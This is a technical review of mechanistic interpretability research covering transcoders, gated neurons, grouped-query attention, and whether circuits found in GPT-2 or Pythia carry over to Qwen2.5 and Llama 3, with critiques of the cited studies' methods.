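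In a six-layer language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues studied a feature that fires on words such as "not" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good". Two eigenvalues stood out, at 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel. When a negation feature is also active, the positive eigenvector dominates. The two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example because it was clear.

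They then approximated many features in three language models. With one eigenvector, the average correlation with the true activation was about 0.65, and with two, most features exceeded 0.75. These correlations cover only inputs on which the feature was active, so they do not measure how often the approximation predicts a feature that is absent. The output directions came from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis of a deep model still depends on a dataset.

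Bilinear layers seem to perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU. In Shazeer's experiments, they did better than ReLU and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear and SwiGLU models reached the same loss when trained for the same time, but the bilinear model was slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data. The largest language model whose features they analysed has only 16 layers, so this is limited evidence about models the size of Llama 3.

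In a SwiGLU layer, each neuron's term in Q also contains the factor sigmoid(g), which depends on the input. Q is therefore different for every input, and no single set of eigenvectors describes the layer. The four cases in the first table show the error from ignoring this factor. When the gate is positive, the bilinear formula gives 6 and −6, fairly close to the true activations of 5.3 and −5.3. When the gate is negative, it also gives 6 and −6, but the true activations are 0.7 and −0.7. The formula thus describes strongly active SwiGLU neurons reasonably well but greatly overstates the effect of neurons whose gates are nearly closed. Using the method exactly requires training a model with bilinear layers.

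### Transcoders

Transcoders can be applied to any existing model because they imitate what a feed-forward layer does without using its activation function. The version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) studied in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  output = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the layer's input and z is a long list of feature activations. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the layer's real output, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations that keeps most of them at zero.

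Each transcoder feature has one reading vector and one output vector, so the connection between two features has a fixed strength if the normalisation scale is held constant. The same is true of two ungated neurons, but not of gated neurons. For example, if an earlier neuron adds 1 to both readings of a SwiGLU neuron, the activation rises by 6.1 if the readings were 2 and 3, but falls by 0.2 if they were −2 and −3.

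Fixed connections let researchers interpret a feature without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the token embeddings of GPT-2 Small by the reading vector of a first-layer feature. The tokens with the highest scores included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and similar surnames. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the models in their study have ungated neurons.

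The drawback of this simplicity is that a transcoder may compute the layer's output differently from the layer itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the resulting explanation may fail on unfamiliar data, and describes a possible remedy, Jacobian matching, which penalises differences between the derivatives of the transcoder and those of the original model. *Weight-based Decomposition* makes a more basic objection, that transcoders bypass the feed-forward layer instead of explaining it. Gating could make the mismatch worse. Doubling both the gate input and the linear input of a strongly active SwiGLU neuron roughly quadruples its activation, while a ReLU feature grows linearly above its threshold. A transcoder may therefore need several features to approximate one neuron.

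To measure how much of a transcoder corresponds to the layer it imitates, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 transcoders for neuron features, meaning features whose reading and output vectors both closely match those of one sign of a single neuron. In late layers, neuron features accounted for about half of all feature activations but a much smaller share of the features, because they fire more than ten times as often as other features on average. They were rare in early layers.

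Neuron features were also far more reproducible. The table compares transcoders that differ only in the random seed of their training.

| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features | Neuron features also found with another seed | Other features also found with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 7,600 (94%) | 2,200 (9%) |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 10,500 (91%) | 11,500 (1%) |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features recur across seeds. The table shows that neuron features recur at a higher rate than other features, but about half of the recurring features in the largest transcoder were not neuron features. Their other evidence also supports a difference between the two groups. The transcoders' derivatives matched those of the original layers mainly on neuron features, and the weights of the other features stayed closer to their random starting values.

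The other features are still useful because they include detectors for two-word phrases, which are missing among the neurons of dense models. These features may be less necessary in mixture-of-experts models. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons, the best neuron's strongest example contained the right phrase 20 per cent of the time.

### Tracing circuits through gated neurons

If so many transcoder features are neurons, one could trace circuits through the neurons. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B and found small circuits for subject-verb agreement. These were about the same size as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, and about as accurate.

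The attribution method RelP has to divide credit between the two readings of a gated neuron. If the gate reading is 2 and the input reading is 3, the activation is 5.3. Multiplying each reading by its gradient, with the sigmoid factor held constant, gives 5.3 for each, which adds up to twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient, which gives each reading 2.6. This equal split is a convention. If a neuron's gate were open on almost every text and only its input reading varied, whatever kept the gate open would still get half of the credit.

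Arora and colleagues then traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with informative descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one that promotes naming a capital. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

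Arora and colleagues label each neuron with the sign of its activation. 13 of the 23 neurons contributed through negative activations, including the one that could change the answer on its own. A description based only on that neuron's highest positive activations would have missed its role.

The rescaling experiments show that these neurons affect the answer. The experiments are weaker evidence that the whole circuit is understandable, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their readable descriptions and left most of the 257 unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

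Transcoders can still capture more of a computation than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from neurons and from transcoders with similar numbers of active units. The neuron graphs accounted for less of the model's computation, on a standard measure, than graphs built from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but more than graphs built from another common type of transcoder.

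Studying circuits for chosen tasks doesn't show whether the same neurons work together in ordinary text. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for recurring groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing tasks in advance. For each of 10 million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer with the greatest estimated effect on the next token. They then grouped neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and tested groups of up to 128 neurons on another 10 million prompts.

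A group passed on a prompt if it met three conditions within some set of layers:

1. Disabling the group changed the prediction substantially.
2. Disabling all the other neurons in those layers, apart from a few that are important on most kinds of text, changed it very little.
3. Disabling the group and the other neurons together changed it substantially, which shows that the layers mattered for this prompt.

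After "an", a group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that start with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same, to measure how much the prediction changed when they disabled neurons. On 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", disabling the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Disabling the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, except for four generally important ones, gave only 0.053.

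The six neurons can largely replace one another. Disabling any one of them had almost no further effect, although one was much stronger than the rest when tested alone. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, disabling one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

At least one group passed on 10.3 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. On 8.7 per cent, a single group accounted for at least four layers. Neurons therefore had modest success as units of analysis. A prompt counts if a group explains the contribution of just one layer, so even these predictions are only partly explained. But the search could have missed groups, because it looked only at the last token of each prompt and assigned every neuron to only one group at each level of detail.

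The search also ignored the sign of activations. Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by the absolute size of their effect and represented each neuron as a single node in their graph of connections. If a neuron promotes one word when its activation is positive and an opposing word when it is negative, the node combines both uses, so the search may merge two unrelated groups or miss one of them. Giving each neuron two nodes, one for each sign, would address this.

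None of these studies shows that gating makes circuits easier to trace. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may let a model represent more features while keeping few neurons active, but they tested only gated models. One could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with SwiGLU and one with GELU, and comparing how many neurons each needs for the same task.

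## Whether findings carry over between model families

Many findings so far come from a single model family, often GPT-2. A claim that another model has "the same mechanism" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim of similarity between two models is that they behave the same way. For example, both might complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. A stronger claim is that both contain the same kind of component, such as an attention head that attends to the previous token. The strongest is that these components connect to form the same circuit. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small to heads that copy a name to the output, backup heads and inhibition heads. Another model could give the right answer without this arrangement.

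Components of the same kind can have different weights in different models. For example, previous-token heads in GPT-2 and Gemma 7B can differ in this way, so a weight-based test designed for one model may miss these heads in the other.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five ways components of two models can correspond: what they do, how deep they are in the network, when they appear in training, which other components they work with, and where they lie in weight or activation space. An attention head's number within its layer is not one of them, because the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary.

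### How much varies within one architecture

Two models with the same architecture and training data still differ if they start from different random weights. These differences give a baseline for comparing model families.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested whether individual neurons recur across five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in random seed. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted the average they got after randomly rotating the other models' neuron activations, and called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

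Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or about 1.3 per cent, had close matches in separately trained copies of the model. The share was also about 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small. If a GPT-2 neuron has no counterpart in Llama, that is weak evidence about architecture, because the neuron would probably have no counterpart in a separately trained GPT-2 either. The method misses some similarities because it looks for one-to-one matches, and a feature may occupy one neuron in one model and several in another.

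Universal neurons were often easy to interpret. Some responded to a single token, others to the previous token, a grammatical category or a topic. Eighteen of the 26 letters each had a universal neuron that responded most strongly to that letter. Others responded to absolute position, mainly in the first three layers, which extends the OPT result to GELU neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that more than 80 per cent of universal neurons remained universal at later stages. Disabling them significantly increased the loss.

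Patterns across whole layers were much more consistent. In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that promote a coherent set of next tokens became more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that suppress such a set were predominant in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, although Pythia, unlike GPT-2, has RoPE and parallel sublayers. The distribution of neuron roles across layers may therefore carry over between families even when single neurons do not.

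Trott measured how strongly attention heads attended to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. In every size, heads that favoured the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. The layer in which these heads appeared varied much more, between seeds as well as sizes. If a head appears in layer 8 of one model and layer 12 of another, researchers should therefore check several seeds before attributing the shift to architecture.

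Published models from different families usually differ in training data, tokeniser, size and training procedure as well as architecture, so a difference in their circuits could come from any of these.

### Grouped-query attention

Grouped-query attention, which Ainslie and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each head its own queries but lets several heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory, because a model must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. With h query heads and n sets of keys and values, each group contains r = h/n heads, and head i computes

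output of head i = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d) V_g,  where g = ⌊i/r⌋

Here d is the head's dimension, and ⌊i/r⌋ is i/r rounded down. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two sets of keys and values per layer, so heads 0 to 5 use the first set and heads 6 to 11 use the second.

Each head in a group still has its own attention pattern and its own part of the output matrix W_O, so the heads can attend to different tokens and write in different directions. But they share W_V, so they read the same information from any given token. For a feed-forward neuron with reading weights w, the contribution of token t through head i is still w · W_O W_V t, where only W_O differs between heads in the group.

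When heads share keys and values, researchers can still change the query, attention pattern or output of one head without affecting the others, but changing a key or value affects every head in the group. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, setting one set of values to zero zeroes the output of six of the 12 heads in that layer. In Pythia-1.4B, where heads don't share keys or values, the same operation zeroes the output of one of 16.

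Software can obscure this difference. TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording and changing activations, presents the key and value weights as if every query head had its own, but it stores one copy per group and repeats it when calculating attention, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*. A setting described in the source code (TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/*) determines whether researchers intervene on values once per group or once per query head. Studies should report this setting because it determines what "one head" means.

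### Circuits in Pythia and Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that grouped-query attention makes circuits easier to find. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect object identification, completing a repeated random sequence (which induction heads do), and recalling facts such as the capital of France.

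He mainly measured how many heads he had to disable, one after another, to remove 80 per cent of a model's performance on the task. For factual recall, he used two sets of facts: those that each model knew, and those that all three models in its family knew.

| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
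| Repeated sequences | No measurable circuit | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts the model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts the whole family knows | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every Qwen2.5 model needed fewer ablations than the Pythia model of similar size. On indirect object identification, disabling the top head made the two smaller Qwen2.5 models rank the wrong name above the right one, and it cut the 7B model's margin in favour of the right name by 90 per cent.

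Venkatesh also reports that Qwen2.5's circuits are more stable. Its most important heads for factual recall were the same for both sets of facts. In Pythia-6.9B, the top head was in layer 4 for the first set and layer 16 for the second, and the number of ablations rose from 4 to 93.

Within Qwen2.5, the location of factual recall changed with model size. Disabling all attention in layer 0, the first layer, reduced accuracy by 36 per cent in the 0.5B model, 97 per cent in the 1.5B model and 93 per cent in the 7B model. The top head was in layer 4 of the smallest model and layer 0 of the others. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but three sizes are too few to tell whether the change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters is sudden or gradual. The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest model, giving eight ablations for factual recall in the text and one in the table.

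### Other explanations for the difference

The ablation counts for the two families are probably not in the same unit. Venkatesh notes that disabling one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disables every query head that uses it. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five top-ranked heads for indirect object identification all share one set of keys and values, as would be expected if the ranking listed the same ablation five times.

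Dividing the number of ablations by the number of separate units in the model can correct for this. Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads, while Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 sets of keys and values. In the larger pair, the Pythia model has 1,024 heads and the Qwen2.5 model has 112 sets. The table is based on the assumption that each Qwen2.5 ablation removed a different set.

| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
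|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Repeated sequences | 5.7% | 10.7% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Facts the model knows | 9.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Facts the whole family knows | 13.0% | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.9% |

By this measure, Pythia's circuits are more concentrated for indirect object identification and repeated sequences, and Qwen2.5's are clearly more concentrated only for factual recall. The share is also an imperfect measure, because a larger model may have more heads that are irrelevant to the task. A fairer experiment would disable single query heads in both families, or disable groups of heads in Pythia that make up the same fraction of a layer.

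The stability comparison has a similar problem. In Qwen2.5, 70 to 86 per cent of the facts that each model recalled were ones that the whole family recalled, so the two tests used mostly the same facts. The overlap was only 32 per cent for Pythia-1.4B and 24 per cent for Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-160M, where the overlap was 92 per cent, the number of ablations did not change.

The layer 0 result may reflect something the model needs for almost any text, rather than a circuit for facts. In both larger Qwen2.5 models, the same shared set of keys and values in layer 0 was the most important for both factual recall and indirect object identification. As a control, Venkatesh disabled random heads in middle layers, but this does not test whether the layer 0 heads have a general role. Measuring the loss on ordinary text with those heads disabled would test this. Replacing their values with averages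 instead of zeros would also make the test fairer, as with Llama 2's massive activations.

Even if the difference is real, grouped-query attention is only one of many possible causes. The table lists the others.

| Difference | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of sublayers | Parallel | Attention, then feed-forward |
| RoPE | On 25% of dimensions | On all dimensions |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
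| Neurons | GELU | SwiGLU |
| Layers and query heads per layer, at about 1.5B | 24 and 16 | 28 and 12 |
| Vocabulary | About 50,000 tokens | About 152,000 tokens |
| Training data | About 300 billion tokens | A different, much larger collection |
| Training procedure | Pythia's own | Qwen's own |
| Prompts for factual recall | Sentences to complete | Questions and answers |

The order of sublayers could make layer 0 look like a bottleneck in Qwen2.5 even if both families had multi-head attention. Disabling attention in layer 0 disrupts that layer's neurons in Qwen2.5 but leaves them unchanged in Pythia, whose attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel.

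Venkatesh acknowledges that he cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training, but he considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether heads share keys and values. Ainslie and colleagues showed how to convert a trained multi-head model to grouped-query attention, so one could also convert a Pythia model and compare it with an unconverted copy given the same extra training.

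### Factual recall in other grouped-query models

Llama 3 shares grouped-query attention with Qwen2.5 but differs from it in other ways, so it is a partial test. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) studied factual recall in 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model knew.

One study added noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject, such as a person's name, then restored one attention or feed-forward output at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token helped most. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. The pattern persisted when every subject was a single token.

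Choe and colleagues got a different result in a second experiment, where they restored the stream but kept one sublayer's output corrupted. The table shows how much of the recovery disappeared when they did this at the layers where the effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Attention corrupted | Feed-forward corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
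| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, feed-forward layers are more important in every model, including Qwen2.5. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a single corrupted attention layer. They therefore set the attention or feed-forward outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were still related to the subject. In Qwen2.5, blocking early attention greatly reduced this count. Zeroing five layers blocks more of the alternative routes, but it also disturbs the model much more than corrupting one layer, so the evidence that Qwen2.5 relies on early attention is mixed.

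Grouped-query attention alone cannot explain why some models rely more on early attention, because Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B also have it and rely mainly on early feed-forward layers. Choe and colleagues also found no consistent relationship with feed-forward width, number of heads or vocabulary size. Results also varied within model families. Blocking early attention caused a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B, and early attention contributed substantially in GPT-2 Large in the restoration experiment.

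DeepSeek made its distilled models by further training existing Qwen and Llama models on the output of its R1 model. The distilled models mostly kept the pattern of the model they started from, which suggests that the difference comes from the original architecture or pretraining rather than later training.

These results concern where a model recalls facts, while Venkatesh's ablation counts measure how few heads it needs, so Llama 3 could still have attention circuits concentrated in a few heads. Applying his procedure to Llama 3, with the same units for every model, would test this.

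### Comparing many families at once

Other studies compare whole representations. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and works even when the models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

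One study divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Models may therefore encode a problem in similar ways but process it differently. Some of the late divergence could also come from differences in vocabulary, since the last layers prepare scores for different sets of tokens.

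High similarity between two models' representations does not show that they have learned the same mechanism. Untrained models had an average centered kernel alignment (CKA, a measure of similarity) of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture. They also compare the effect of single heads in multi-head and grouped-query models, but this comparison is unreliable because they class Qwen2.5-1.5B as multi-head when it uses grouped-query attention.

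Comparing circuits between models requires a way to match their components. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) matches features whose activations correlate, and divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 68, the overlap is 68/132, or 0.52.

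| Models compared | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | Winograd-style pronoun problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama 7B and 70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The overlap is highest for arithmetic and within the Llama family. Pythia's circuits are closer to Llama's than to GPT-2's. This may be partly because Pythia and Llama both use RoPE and GPT-2 does not, but the models also differ in size and training data. Interpreting these figures requires a baseline, the overlap between two copies of the same model trained from different random seeds. If that baseline were also about 0.7 for factual questions, most of the difference between Llama 7B and 70B would be normal variation between training runs.

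*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns a sparse mapping from the components of one model to those of another. It then tests whether the predicted components preserve the second model's behaviour when all other components receive activations from a corrupted prompt. A successful mapping could save researchers a full circuit search in the second model. But because training optimises the mapping for the second model's behaviour, success does not prove that the two circuits work in the same way. The paper cites a 2024 finding by Tigges and colleagues that similar algorithms recur across model sizes and training checkpoints even when the specific components differ.

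Experiments that change one part of the architecture give clearer evidence about causes than exceptions such as OPT-350M, which differs from its relatives in several ways. For example, earlier experiments compared the 125M models with and without position embeddings, and the 7B models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained with different normalisation and activation functions. But these experiments measured positional neurons and attention sinks, not circuits for tasks such as factual recall.

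### How software handles the differences

Researchers usually apply their methods through a library that gives the parts of different models the same names. This makes comparisons easier, but the same name can refer to different calculations.

Older versions of TransformerLens rewrote each supported model in the library's own code. By default, they also folded normalisation into the weights and centred the weights that write to the residual stream. Version 3 works directly with the original Hugging Face model and leaves the weights unchanged unless the user requests the old processing. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, any difference between a rewritten model and the original was a potential source of bugs.

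The new default can change a result even when the model is the same. In the earlier LayerNorm example, folding removed the apparent connection between two neurons, so the same analysis could find a connection in version 3 and none in version 2. A study that compares weights across families should state which processing it used.

TransformerLens has an adapter for each architecture that records details including the type of normalisation, the position encoding, whether neurons are gated and the number of sets of keys and values. Some models need special treatment. The adapter for Gemma rescales the token embeddings, and the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* page describes one for Baichuan2 Chat that normalises the rows of the unembedding matrix. The documentation does not always describe the models correctly. The *Architecture Adapter Specification* groups GPT-NeoX,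 the architecture of Pythia, with GPT-2 as having standard position embeddings, but GPT-NeoX uses RoPE.

*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) only renames the parts of Hugging Face models. When it loads a model, it checks that outputs have the expected shape, attention weights sum to one and interventions change the output. These checks are useful because a Hugging Face update once changed the output format of Qwen and Llama layers and caused errors in many interpretability experiments without warning. But the checks can't confirm that two parts with the same name do the same job, and a model with an extra trained key could fail the attention check even when it is working correctly.

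In late 2025, nnterp's common interface did not yet give access to attention weights in DBRX, GPT-OSS, Qwen2-MoE or StableLM. For all models, it also lacked access to queries, keys, values and the activations of individual feed-forward neurons. Researchers could still access these through each model's original names, but then had to account for differences between architectures on their own.

### Rechecking a GPT-2 finding in a Llama-type model

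Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that switch attention heads off by making them attend to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The clearest example is neuron 3,594 in layer 4, which acts on head 0 in layer 5 (counting from zero).

For a neuron with output weights u, scaled to length 1, they calculated

score = uᵀ W_Qᵀ k_BOS

where W_Q is the head's query matrix and k_BOS is its key for the BOS token. If the score is positive, activating the neuron turns the query towards the BOS key. The head then attends more to BOS and writes less to the stream, because BOS contributes little. In the median head, the vector it writes for BOS is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

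Suppose the BOS token has an attention score of 1 and ten other tokens have scores of 0. BOS then receives 21 per cent of the attention. If the neuron adds 3 to the BOS score and leaves the others unchanged, BOS receives 85 per cent, and the contribution of the other tokens falls to a fifth of what it was.

To test the effect, Gurnee and colleagues removed the neuron's contribution from the head's input only. Attention to BOS fell and the head's output grew, as expected from the score.

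The explanation relies on several features of GPT-2, some of which differ in Llama 3.

| What the explanation relies on | Llama 3 | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| The BOS key is the same in every text | True before rotation, if the text starts with BOS | Use BOS as in training and look for other sink tokens |
| The score does not depend on distance | False, because of RoPE | Calculate the score at several distances |
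| Each head has its own keys and values | False, because several heads share them | Calculate scores for each query head and avoid changing shared keys |
| Strong activations are positive | False, because neurons are gated | Test positive and negative activations separately |
| BOS contributes little to the output | Supported by short value vectors in Llama 3 8B | Measure each head's output after W_O |
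| LayerNorm removes the mean | False, because the model uses RMSNorm | Fold in the gains without subtracting the mean, and record the scale |

RoPE and gating could each reverse the effect. With RoPE, if the 3 points came entirely from a pair of dimensions that rotates by 0.001 radians per token and is aligned at distance zero, the neuron would add 1.6 points to the BOS score at a distance of 1,000 tokens and subtract 1.2 at 2,000. With gating, the neuron's activation could change sign. It would then lower the BOS score by 3 points and reduce BOS's share of the attention to about 1 per cent, which would switch the head on.

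Two parts of the explanation should carry over to Llama 3 unchanged. Llama 3 is pre-norm, so the neuron's output reaches later heads through the residual stream, and the BOS token is an attention sink in many of the model's heads. The Gemma head that detects apostrophes also shows that a slowly rotating pair of dimensions can keep attention on BOS for thousands of tokens.

The Stanford replications of GPT-2 that Gurnee and colleagues used divide attention scores by the layer number plus one, according to the TransformerLens reference page. A raw score in layer 5 is therefore six times the value used to compute attention, apart from the usual scaling by head dimension. Llama has no such division, so researchers should compare changes in attention rather than raw scores.

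For a practical replication, researchers would score all pairs of neurons and query heads at several distances, then repeat the removal experiment on the highest-scoring pairs at those distances. They should separate positive from negative activations and include random neurons for comparison. If attention to BOS falls and the head's output grows, Llama contains the same kind of component. To show that it has the same circuit, they would also have to find what activates the neuron and which later components depend on the head.
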